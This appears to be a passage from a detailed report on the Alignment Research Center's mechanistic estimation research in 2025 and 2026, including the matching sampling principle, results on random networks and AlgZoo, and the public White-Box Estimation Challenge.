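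In the other variation, θ is any computer program, forced to stop after a million steps, and a single estimator has to handle every such program. A network of any architecture can be written as one of these programs with only a fixed amount of extra code, so solving this case would solve the problem for every architecture. ARC is thus claiming that the principle covers every computation that finishes in a reasonable time.

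Neyman suggested one way to approach the general problem. A program is compressible, in his sense, if a much shorter program can quickly reconstruct it. ARC would first look for an estimator that works on incompressible programs without any explanation. For a compressible program, the explanation would be its compressed form, and the estimator would analyse that instead. This relies on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the program compressible. In 2026, Winer still considered some kind of compression the best guess for how to represent structure, but described many of ARC's thoughts on the subject as "half-baked".

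### Explanations that nobody verifies

The principle does not require the estimator to check that its explanation is true. By contrast, in the no-coincidence conjecture, which ARC had published in February 2025, a checking algorithm must reject all possible advice about nearly every random circuit.

The Alignment Research Center gave two reasons for accepting unverified explanations. First, if somebody proves the "train and explain" version for an architecture, the proof already guarantees accurate estimates on average over training runs, so checking each explanation would add nothing. Second, some true explanations have no short verification. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of the parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An explaining algorithm that had access to the search could report this but could not give a short proof of it,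 so the estimator would have to accept the explanation without verification.

ARC also worked out what verification would require. Suppose a network behaves like a table of N coin flips, with a new table for each setting of its parameters, and an adversary picks the table whose average is furthest from one half. With |θ| bits of parameters, there are 2<sup>|θ|</sup> possible tables. The squared gap between the chosen table's average and one half is then roughly |θ|/N times the variance of a single output. An estimator based only on the table being random would return one half, so its squared error would be that large.

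Multiplying the estimator's running time by |θ| fixes this. If the table has fewer than |θ|/ε² entries, the estimator can check them all. If the table has more, |θ|/N is smaller than ε², so presuming an even split is already accurate enough. But for a network with a trillion parameters, the estimator would take at least a trillion times longer, which Neyman did not expect to be feasible.

The second reason is convincing, since requiring verification would exclude some true explanations. The first holds only if developers have the proof. If they used an explaining algorithm because it had done well in tests, they would have no such guarantee, and a false explanation could hide the behaviour they were looking for. They would be trusting the explanation because of the algorithm's past performance, which is the kind of inference the estimator itself is not allowed to make.

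### Events too rare to sample

Matching sampling is a weak requirement for the task that motivates it. Hilton described that task as estimating probabilities below one in a billion from perhaps a billion runs. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a trillion. With a billion runs, the principle allows a squared error of about 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or 10<sup>−21</sup>. An estimate of zero falls within that limit, because its squared error is (10<sup>−12</sup>)², or 10<sup>−24</sup>, which is a thousand times smaller.

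An estimator could therefore meet the standard while returning zero for every event too rare to sample. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that once a probability falls below 1/N, taking N samples is worse than guessing zero. An estimate of zero would be useless for training because developers could not reduce it further.

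Part of ARC's answer is that it expects a mechanistic estimator good enough for the worst case to greatly outperform sampling on trained networks. Another part is that M can be any computation, including a program that performs importance sampling on a network and returns the result. For that program, the principle requires a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as importance sampling, in about the same time. Hilton confirmed in his talk that the strongest forms of the conjecture require ARC to outperform every sampling method. This helps with any rare event that a clever sampler can find, but not when finding an example is infeasible, as with an input that produces a chosen SHA-256 output.

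In 2026, ARC made the claim more ambitious. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, given the history of how training or some other process selected the parameters. They argue that it should never be better to check things blindly than to choose deliberately what to check. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without playing any games. Christiano went further in *Returning to ARC* (2026), writing that ARC believes that, for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional computation than estimates from the best empirical method.

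An estimator that met Christiano's version would eventually outperform sampling by a wide margin, but this could require more computation than anyone has. For a particular catastrophe, the estimate has to become accurate with the computation available to the developers. ARC's hope for rare events therefore depends on how much structure trained networks turn out to have, which the principle does not establish.

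### Who can check success, and what would refute it

In 2021, ARC itself judged whether a strategy had survived, and the result depended on how hard people had looked for failures. Under the 2025 standard, an outsider can test a proposed estimator on a network by running an enormous number of samples to find the true average, then comparing the estimator's error with that of a sampling method given the same computation. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model "really knew" something. The outsider would need ARC's judgement only on whether the estimator was mechanistic, and would need a proof that it works for every setting of the parameters.

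It is now harder to show that an approach has failed. In 2021, one coherent story about a thief was enough to rule out a training strategy. Today, if an estimator does worse than sampling on a trained network, the explanation may be at fault, and a better one may exist. Even an estimator that fails with every possible explanation does not refute the principle, which claims only that some estimator works. To refute it, someone would have to prove that no mechanistic estimator can match sampling for some architecture, and that proof would require a definition of "mechanistic".

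The test is much easier to interpret for random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that random problems need no explanation because they contain no learned structure to describe, so a bad result can't be blamed on a missing explanation. ARC studied these problems first, as a base case for trained networks. Solving them tests the estimator, but not whether good explanations exist or can be found.

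In practice, a long run of failures on problems with structure could count against the principle. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described ARC's work as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thought that if it failed, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. His post describes in some detail what success would look like, but does not name a result that would lead ARC to give up.

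## Results measured against sampling, 2025 to 2026

ARC first tested the matching sampling principle on random problems, where the estimator needs no explanation. Eric Neyman wrote in *ARC progress update*, a forum copy of the November 2025 announcement, that ARC had an algorithm for intersections of random half-spaces, believed it had one for random neural networks, and had made "substantial progress" on networks with one trained layer.

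### Random half-spaces

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In ARC's problem, each boundary passes through the origin, and a random vector points towards the side that forms the half-space. Given k such vectors, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that a certain one-layer neural network outputs only zeros. ARC regarded the task as something of a toy problem but learned a lot from solving it.

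Each half-space contains half of all points, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/2<sup>k</sup>. This is too low when the vectors point in similar directions. For example, two half-spaces whose vectors are 60 degrees apart share a third of all points, but the estimate is a quarter.

Neyman outlined an algorithm that adds one vector at a time:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply it by a function that equals 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside.
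3. Replace the product with the low-degree polynomial that fits it best, measured by squared error over random points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining vector, then compute the exact average of the final polynomial.

Without the third step, the function would become more complicated with every vector. In the 60-degree example, a polynomial of degree 0 gives the crude estimate of 0.25. If the points are normally distributed, degree 1 gives about 0.330 and degree 3 gives about 0.333, which is almost exactly right. With a larger computing budget, the estimator can use a higher degree.

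The hard part was finding the best polynomial quickly enough. Ordinary linear regression would take time proportional to the square of the number of coefficients. ARC avoided this by using Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, and so on), which are uncorrelated with one another when z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Neyman reported that the algorithm competed with sampling in theory and in practice, although it was technically too slow in a range of cases that mattered less to ARC.

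The algorithm relies on the vectors being equally likely to point in any direction. ARC believed it could handle one special case in which the vectors favour some directions, but it had no general solution. It also had no solution for half-spaces that a learning algorithm had chosen, and did not know whether these would require an explanation.

### Random products

In 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* placed the half-space problem in a larger family. Each problem asks for the average of a product F(c<sub>1</sub>, x) × … × F(c<sub>k</sub>, x) over random x, where the estimator knows c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>k</sub>. In ARC's three main examples, every factor is 0 or 1:

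| Problem | The i-th factor is 1 when | The average of the product is |
|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | Point x lies in the i-th half-space | The share of points in every half-space |
| Random logical formula | Assignment x satisfies the i-th clause | The share of assignments that make the formula true |
| Permanent of a random n × n matrix of 0s and 1s | Permutation x picks a 1 from row i | The permanent divided by n! |

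As before, the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and then simplifies. ARC calls the product so far the "head" and the product of the remaining factors the "tail". The goal is only to estimate the average of head times tail, so the estimator can discard features of the head that are unlikely to affect that average. It identifies them by treating the tail as a random function from a known distribution.

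These features are eigenfunctions of a kernel that describes how the tail's values at different points vary together. The estimator keeps the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue it discards limits the error. This works if the problem has enough symmetry for the estimator to find and use the eigenfunctions quickly.

ARC matched or outperformed sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and random formulas. ARC's second method for formulas, based on random walks, goes slightly beyond purely random problems because it allows an adversary to choose the sizes of certain coefficients as long as their signs are random.

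ARC was "further behind" on permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s. If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial. A 10 × 10 permanent has 3,628,800 terms, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and no two terms are correlated. Guessing that their average is 0 therefore has an expected squared error of 1/3,628,800, and sampling would need about 3.6 million terms to do as well. With 0s and 1s, terms that share an entry are correlated, because they are all 0 if that entry is 0.

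### Wide random networks

ARC's most substantial result concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of deep network. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function to every result. The activation function in this work is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Wu and colleagues gave every layer the same width n and drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The inputs are also drawn from a normal distribution. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over these inputs. Estimating the average over all random networks as well would be easy, because it is 0 by symmetry.

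The method refines cumulant propagation, from ARC's 2022 paper. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order K. Matrix multiplication is straightforward because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow from the cumulants of its parts. The activation function is harder, so the method approximates it with Hermite polynomials.

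If the input to a ReLU is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The first hidden layer receives weighted sums of normal inputs, and these sums are also normal, so the method is exact for a network with one hidden layer. Later layers receive sums of values that have already passed through a ReLU. These sums are only approximately normal, and their third and higher cumulants describe how they deviate from a normal distribution.

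Wu and colleagues made two changes to the plain method. Without them, its error stopped falling with width and it could no longer compete with sampling. The first change was to treat cumulants separately when they involve the same neuron more than once. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n in a network of width n, or 1/16 at width 256, so terms that contain high powers of it are safe to drop. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The second change, which applies when K is odd, was to track one extra number that summarises the next order.

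*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discovered these details only because it had made outperforming sampling its goal. This is good evidence that the new standard was useful. The 2022 paper had tested cumulant propagation against a list of desired properties, but those tests did not show how to make it accurate on wide networks.

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². They proved first that the basic method can match this, up to a constant factor, and second that storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to n/ε², provided ε² is no larger than about 1/n². At width 256, this would be 256 times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors.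 The error is an average over random weights, so the theorems don't guarantee a good estimate for every network. They also don't cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it.

The researchers tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and found the true averages by running about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling, outperformed it by a factor of at most about 10. Results were similar for two other activation functions.

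With eight hidden layers, the method became worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)<sup>K</sup>, where L is the number of hidden layers. If the error grows at that rate, going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies it by 4⁴, or 256, when K is 4. Sampling's error doesn't increase with depth. The method would beat sampling again in a wider network, but nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

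The method also does poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The theorems show only that the error shrinks as the network gets wider, not that more computation keeps improving the estimate for a network of fixed width.

The method compares better with sampling on arithmetic operations than on running time. The code repeats some calculations because it does not fully exploit symmetries among the cumulants, and the researchers subtracted these repeats from their count. The method often took longer to run than sampling. ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code and expected further work to fix this.

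### Rare events and training

Matching sampling on average outputs would not be enough for ARC's safety plans, because an estimate of zero can satisfy the principle when an event is too rare to sample. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested their method on rare events. In a network with four hidden layers, they replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

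With K set to 3, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about one in 570,000. It outperformed every baseline, including guessing zero, down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about one in 57 million. This is much stronger evidence for ARC's plan than the average-output result, although a random neuron exceeding 3 is a far simpler event than a trained model misbehaving.

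Another experiment used the estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. Gradient descent reduced a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns.

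They also acknowledge that Fischer and colleagues (2022) had trained small models in a similar way, including on images of handwritten digits. That work concentrated on means and covariances. ARC extended the method to cumulants of any order and worked out its error on wide random networks.

### One trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained networks used an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer to match a target function. Neyman divided the task into two problems. The first problem is to find an estimator that, given a helpful explanation, matches sampling for every choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer. The second problem is to find an algorithm that reads the full record of training and produces that explanation in time proportional to the record's length.

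Cumulant propagation doesn't solve the first problem. It drops high-order cumulants because they are small in a random network, but the worst choice of second-layer weights could make them large.

ARC instead approximated the number that enters the network's final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The mean, variance and higher cumulants of this number would be enough to estimate the average output. For a polynomial of degree 1, the variance is easy to compute. For example, if z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are independent with variance 1, then 2z<sub>1</sub> + 3z<sub>2</sub> has variance 2² + 3² = 13. For higher degrees, the coefficients form tensors (arrays that can have more than two dimensions), and each cumulant is an infinite sum of products of their entries.

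By November 2025, ARC could obtain the tensors by putting them in the explanation. They fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer is wide enough, and ARC believed it could learn them alongside gradient descent. It had only partly worked out how to add up the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to do this by brute force. For a layer that is merely large, it needs to detect negligible parts of the sum early and skip them.

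Neyman was unsure whether the finished algorithm would outperform sampling in practice. It would probably be complicated and therefore slow. But if it matched sampling on the worst possible weights, it might do much better on typical ones.

ARC does not appear to have finished this work. In a 2026 reply to a comment on *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it said it was studying sums of this kind in their own right, partly because harder MLP cases seemed to require them. In June, Winer said that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem with structure, which also suggests that the two-layer case was still unsolved.

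### What ARC had claimed and what it published

None of these results was ready for publication in November 2025, but ARC hoped to publish them in the following months. A year later, the record was mixed:

| Problem | ARC's claim in November 2025 | Published by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | Solved | Working notes on the method |
| Random logical formulas | Solved | Working notes on two methods |
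| Random permanents | Solved for matrices with two equally likely entries | Working notes that leave ARC behind sampling for 0s and 1s |
| Wide random MLPs | An algorithm and a proof sketch, with details still to check | A paper with full proofs, experiments and code |
| MLPs with a trained second layer | Substantial progress | No solution |

In 2025, ARC announced only that its algorithm for random MLPs was competitive with sampling, but the paper proved that it was faster by a factor of the network's width. ARC's 2026 account of permanents was more qualified than its earlier one, and ARC did not comment on the difference. It still hoped to write a paper on random products but said it might not get to it for some time, so it released its internal notes.

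As of mid-November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's blog had no posts newer than Winer's June overview, so it had reported no later results, whether found by people or by AI systems. ARC did want AI systems to help. A commenter on *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggested having an AI agent write estimation algorithms and scoring them on error and computation, but worried that a high-scoring algorithm might have no theoretical basis. ARC replied that it would probably still learn something useful from such algorithms, and it later opened a public contest to find them.

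### AlgZoo

ARC's AlgZoo collection shows that even tiny trained networks are difficult to analyze. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs one of four algorithmic tasks. ARC spent the most time on recurrent neural networks (RNNs) that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of random, normally distributed numbers. An RNN reads one number at a time and updates a set of hidden neurons, using the same weights at every step.

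ARC analysed three of these networks in detail:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, a few operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to obtain by sampling. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC tested its method for the 32-parameter network on copies with random noise added to their weights.

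The 432-parameter network was too deep for the same region-by-region check of its inputs, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles. One neuron roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another roughly stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the sequence 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, for example, the two neurons would hold about 0.5 and 0.2.

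Three more neurons compare the latest number with a maximum. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and each of the other two leaves out one recent number. Leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest number, while leaving out any other doesn't change it. A network that tracked all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima would have the information it needed. ARC built such a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, and it was 99% accurate.

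The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, but ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handmade version. Eleven remained unexplained, and most of those are densely connected to the other neurons. ARC's descriptions of the remaining five are approximate, and it had not worked out how much the approximations matter.

Some readers attempted ARC's challenge to produce a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that matches sampling. One found a linear formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons. Another described how the hidden state encodes the position of the answer. ARC asked the second reader to turn this description into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

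In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet produce the exhaustive explanations it wanted "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied with an AI-written summary of a tool said to compute the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The summary gives the accuracy as 0.953019, with no difference from the sampled figure. This exact match is a reason for doubt, because sampling introduces random error, so an average deduced from the weights should differ slightly from the sampled one. The match suggests that the tool classified the network's mistakes on the same sampled inputs, which would not meet ARC's challenge.

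### The distance to language models

The method for random MLPs starts by treating each layer's values as normally distributed, then corrects for the simplest deviations. Training can make much more complicated deviations important. Suppose nine neurons fire independently, each half the time, and a tenth fires exactly when an odd number of them do. Any nine of the ten neurons are independent, so only a cumulant involving all ten reveals the pattern. A layer of width 256 has roughly 10<sup>24</sup> cumulants of that order, counting every ordering, which is far too many to track without knowing which ones matter.

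The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that an explanation can identify the cumulants that matter and that an algorithm can update this explanation after each step of training. It compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and the updating algorithm to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. Another idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts the simplest version of this idea because, if a network begins by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the useful structure may be in the scrambled result rather than in the weights.

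The three AlgZoo networks that ARC analysed in detail are also narrow and recurrent, so the MLP method would suit them poorly even before training. ARC has not published a method that matches sampling on random RNNs. Neyman expected random RNNs to be much harder than random MLPs because they reuse the same weights at every step, which makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. He thought that solving the random case could be major progress towards the general principle, because RNNs can in theory carry out any computation.

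GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is about 400 million times larger than the AlgZoo network that ARC could not explain. Language models also use transformers, and ARC still listed extending its MLP result even to random transformers as a future project. Language models' inputs come from people, so their distribution cannot be written down exactly, and ARC had barely begun to work on such distributions. A chess-playing network would avoid some of the difficulty with inputs, but Christiano expected its mechanism to be just as hard to explain as a language model's.

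ARC describes understanding AlgZoo as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily perform the same tasks. But success on AlgZoo by hand, which is how researchers analyzed the 10- and 32-parameter networks, would be little evidence about larger models. ARC regards those analyses as a warm-up and wants an algorithm that finds explanations automatically. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training does.

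## A public contest and stated odds, 2026

In late May 2026, ARC invited the public to improve on its algorithm for random networks. It ran the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. AIcrowd's guide for participants, *Concepts*, names "competing with sampling" as the contest's target milestone. An automatic grader scored the entries, so anyone could test an estimator against ARC's 2025 standard on one kind of network without waiting for ARC to judge it.

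### The task and the score

An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random multilayer perceptron, the kind of network in ARC's 2026 paper, and estimates every neuron's average activation over normally distributed inputs. Only the last layer's estimates affect the ranking. The organisers approximate the true averages by running each network on about a billion random inputs.

The program may use up to B arithmetic operations per network. If it uses C, its score for that network is:

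mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

AIcrowd averages this over all the test networks, and lower is better. (The 0.1 was 0.5 when the contest opened.) If a sampling method runs the network on half as many inputs, its expected error doubles and it uses half the compute, so its score stays about the same. To get a better score, an entrant has to get more accuracy out of each operation. If a program exceeds the budget, AIcrowd scores it as if it had predicted all zeros for that network, which in Phase 1 gave a score roughly ten million times higher than a good one.

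AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describe how the task changed between rounds:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened or closed | Opened 28 May | Opened 18 June | Closed 17 October |
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
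| Prizes for the best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs.

ARC allowed any method, including sampling, because it wanted whichever algorithm worked best. It strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It also encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how far AI could get on a research problem with a clear numerical score.

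### Phase 1 favoured sampling

The fullest public account of Phase 1 is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which summarises the methods that other entrants had published. jamesrahenry came 133rd out of 311.

Several entrants independently found the same way to improve on plain sampling. The networks have no biases (constants added at each layer), so doubling an input doubles every activation. The average over all inputs is therefore a known constant times the average over all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) and *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) estimate the average over directions by running the network on about 66,000 of them, spread extremely evenly by a construction from coding theory, and averaging the results.

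This method uses some knowledge of the network's structure, but it is still a form of sampling because it assumes that the untested directions behave like the tested ones. It is therefore not a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense.

A group called Team Puffi entered both kinds of method. Its better entry used evenly spread directions and corrected the result with a mechanistic estimate from the ninth layer, which reduced the error by about 18%. Its other entry was fully mechanistic.

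| Entry | Method | Public score (× 10<sup>−7</sup>) | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference | Plain sampling | 6.47 | |
| skibidi toilet | Evenly spread directions | 0.86 | 7.6 times better |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread directions with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 | 7.1 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
| Team Puffi | Mechanistic | 16.5 | 2.6 times worse |

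These scores were among the best with a published method, but they did not top the leaderboard. The organisers removed the two highest entries, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. According to jamesrahenry, the new first-place entry was still about five times better than evenly spread directions should allow. AIcrowd later confirmed that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

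Depth was the main problem for mechanistic methods, as ARC's paper had suggested it would be. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant's measurements showing that the advantage of ARC's method with third cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry had 77% less error than that method at 32 layers, but nearly eight times the error of using evenly spread directions on the same networks.

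Another participant, jamesrahenry, tested how much better such methods could get by giving one the exact mean and covariance of the neurons at every layer, which no real entry could compute. In jamesrahenry's report, the method would still have come about fifth, with a score of 0.55 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. A winning mechanistic method would therefore have to track more than means and covariances.

The public scores came from 50 networks, and the grader also ran each entry on 50 private ones. The public networks seem to have been unusually easy. A participant found that only about one in 500 random draws would have been as easy. Some entrants may also have tuned their programs to the public networks. A forum post, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, points to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. Even without such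 tuning, the participant skibidi toilet measured an expected score of 1.07 × 10<sup>−7</sup> on 100 new networks, a quarter worse than on the public ones.

### A separate prize for ideas

ARC reserved a fifth of the main prize money for algorithmic contributions, which it judged at its own discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) says the money will go to the method that most improves ARC's understanding of estimation for random networks. ARC preferred new mechanistic ideas to entries that relied heavily on sampling, carefully tuned constants, fast code or indecipherable programs written by a language model. Entrants had to submit a technical report and disclose which parts an AI had written and which explanations they had not checked.

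A Phase 1 discovery shows why ARC needed a second criterion. A participant found that multiplying a simple mechanistic estimate by 0.9921 cut its error to about a third. At 32 layers, the scaled estimate was as accurate as tracking third cumulants and used one five-hundredth of the compute. A second team independently found a multiplier of 0.99278. Nobody has derived the number from the weights, so it improves the score without explaining anything about the network.

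An entrant could win first prize without bringing ARC closer to its goal, because a constant tuned to random networks, or a set of well-spread directions, may not help ARC adapt its estimators to trained networks. The grader also cannot detect whether a method is mechanistic, so ARC still had to judge the part it cared about most.

### Phase 2 favoured mechanistic methods

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd said this was to make methods like ARC's more competitive, though it still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. Phase 2 also required all computation to go through the official counting software, whereas Phase 1 had allowed outside code with a penalty.

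The change had a large effect. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo described a mechanistic entry that ranked around tenth in September, with a public score of 5.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. Plain sampling scored about 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, over 200 times worse. If better-placed samples improved that score sevenfold, as they did in Phase 1, sampling would still be about 30 times worse.

The entry starts from ARC's method with third cumulants, which would have used 3.7 times the budget on these networks. 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to do the same work with fewer operations. Each layer makes the activations depart from a normal distribution in a new way, and later layers carry these effects forward. The entry compresses the older effects, which take up less and less room as they pass through the network. The final version used about a quarter of the budget.

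Tracking fourth cumulants properly took too much computation, so the entry estimates part of them by multiplying the covariances by one number per layer, fitted on eight public networks. This halved the error, the entry's biggest gain in accuracy. 504aldo does not know why the relationship holds. Another participant looked for it in a different calculation and found that it faded with depth, but the two participants turned out to be measuring different quantities. The step may not count as mechanistic in ARC's sense, since nobody has deduced the fitted numbers from the network's structure.

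Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of the entry's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. The post lists 25 ideas that failed, with a measurement or calculation for each. The leader at the time scored about 2.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, twice as good as this entry, and 504aldo could not work out how.

These scores are good evidence that mechanistic methods can beat sampling by a large margin on wide networks, and that outsiders can improve on ARC's versions. They don't show that anyone has solved the problem with network depth that decided Phase 1. Neither phase refutes ARC's expectation about the best *possible* algorithm, because someone may still find a better one.

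Submissions closed on 17 October, and reports were due a week later. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private networks. A participant in the same thread expected the winners to be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd does not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December 2026, so the scores above are provisional. It had originally scheduled a workshop for 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and promised a report on the methods.

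### ARC's review of its agenda

In June, the Alignment Research Center published Mike Winer's review of how its research had developed over about 15 months. Winer wrote that much of what ARC now considered central was missing from both its 2024 overview and Matolcsi's critique, and stressed that this was a personal view.

The plan was still to record structure as a model trains, use it to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. Winer listed five ingredients:

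| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Working for some random problems, including wide random networks |
| A way to detect structure during training and use it as advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understood |
| A way to handle real-world data | Very little work so far, but ARC now had specific technical questions to answer |
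| A definition of the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part of the agenda, in Winer's view |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Optional, and mostly set aside |

The matching sampling principle had changed ARC's agenda the most. It gave ARC many separate problems it could hand to academics who already knew a particular kind of function. For example, one academic might extend the work on random networks to transformers while another studied a problem from physics.

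Real-world data had also begun to look more manageable. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width but an unknown centre, one can use samples to estimate the centre, then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. The error shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary sampling, but it is smaller at every sample size. ARC had not worked out how to do this for anything like the text people send to a chatbot.

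The fourth ingredient raises the question of what to align a model to, which ARC had mostly put off. Winer favoured an AI that keeps its user safe, helps them learn, and leaves hard questions to the person they later become. Training would have to reward the AI for making the world better by that person's eventual judgement, but not for influencing that judgement. This is close to the SmartVault problem. Winer expected it to be years before ARC could test methods for this.

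Anomaly detection was the whole plan in late 2022, but by the time of the review it had become optional, and none of the five ingredients is a reporter that answers questions. The review doesn't state that ARC had abandoned anything.

### Christiano's return and his two bets

Around August 2026, Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he had come back as executive director. Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano had already co-written the paper on random networks that year and was on the contest's organising committee. He planned to spend the next six months mainly on ARC's research, while still working one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

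Christiano presented ARC's work as a backup plan. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would stop working before AI became broadly superhuman. Most of those methods rely either on training happening to produce good behaviour in new situations or on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. If both failed, he expected a chaotic period of months or years with little time for new ideas, so he thought it was worth developing some in advance.

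Christiano said that ARC's success depends mainly on two bets. The first is a general form of the no-coincidence principle, that everything a computer does has a good explanation. For example, someone simulating billiard balls might be surprised to find that they gather on one side of the table. He argued that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough to predict the result. Nobody yet understands GPT-5.6 well enough to predict even how often it solves simple, randomly generated maths problems. Christiano attributed this to the model's size and complexity, not to any difference in kind, and thought the first bet was very likely to succeed.

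The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have both found and explained surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviours, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. Christiano gave this bet less than even odds. The bet is a new version of his 2022 conjecture about how hard it is to find explanations.

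In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he defined ARC's most ambitious goals in three parts:

1. ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
2. The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, and separate what a model has learned about its environment from how its internal machinery works.
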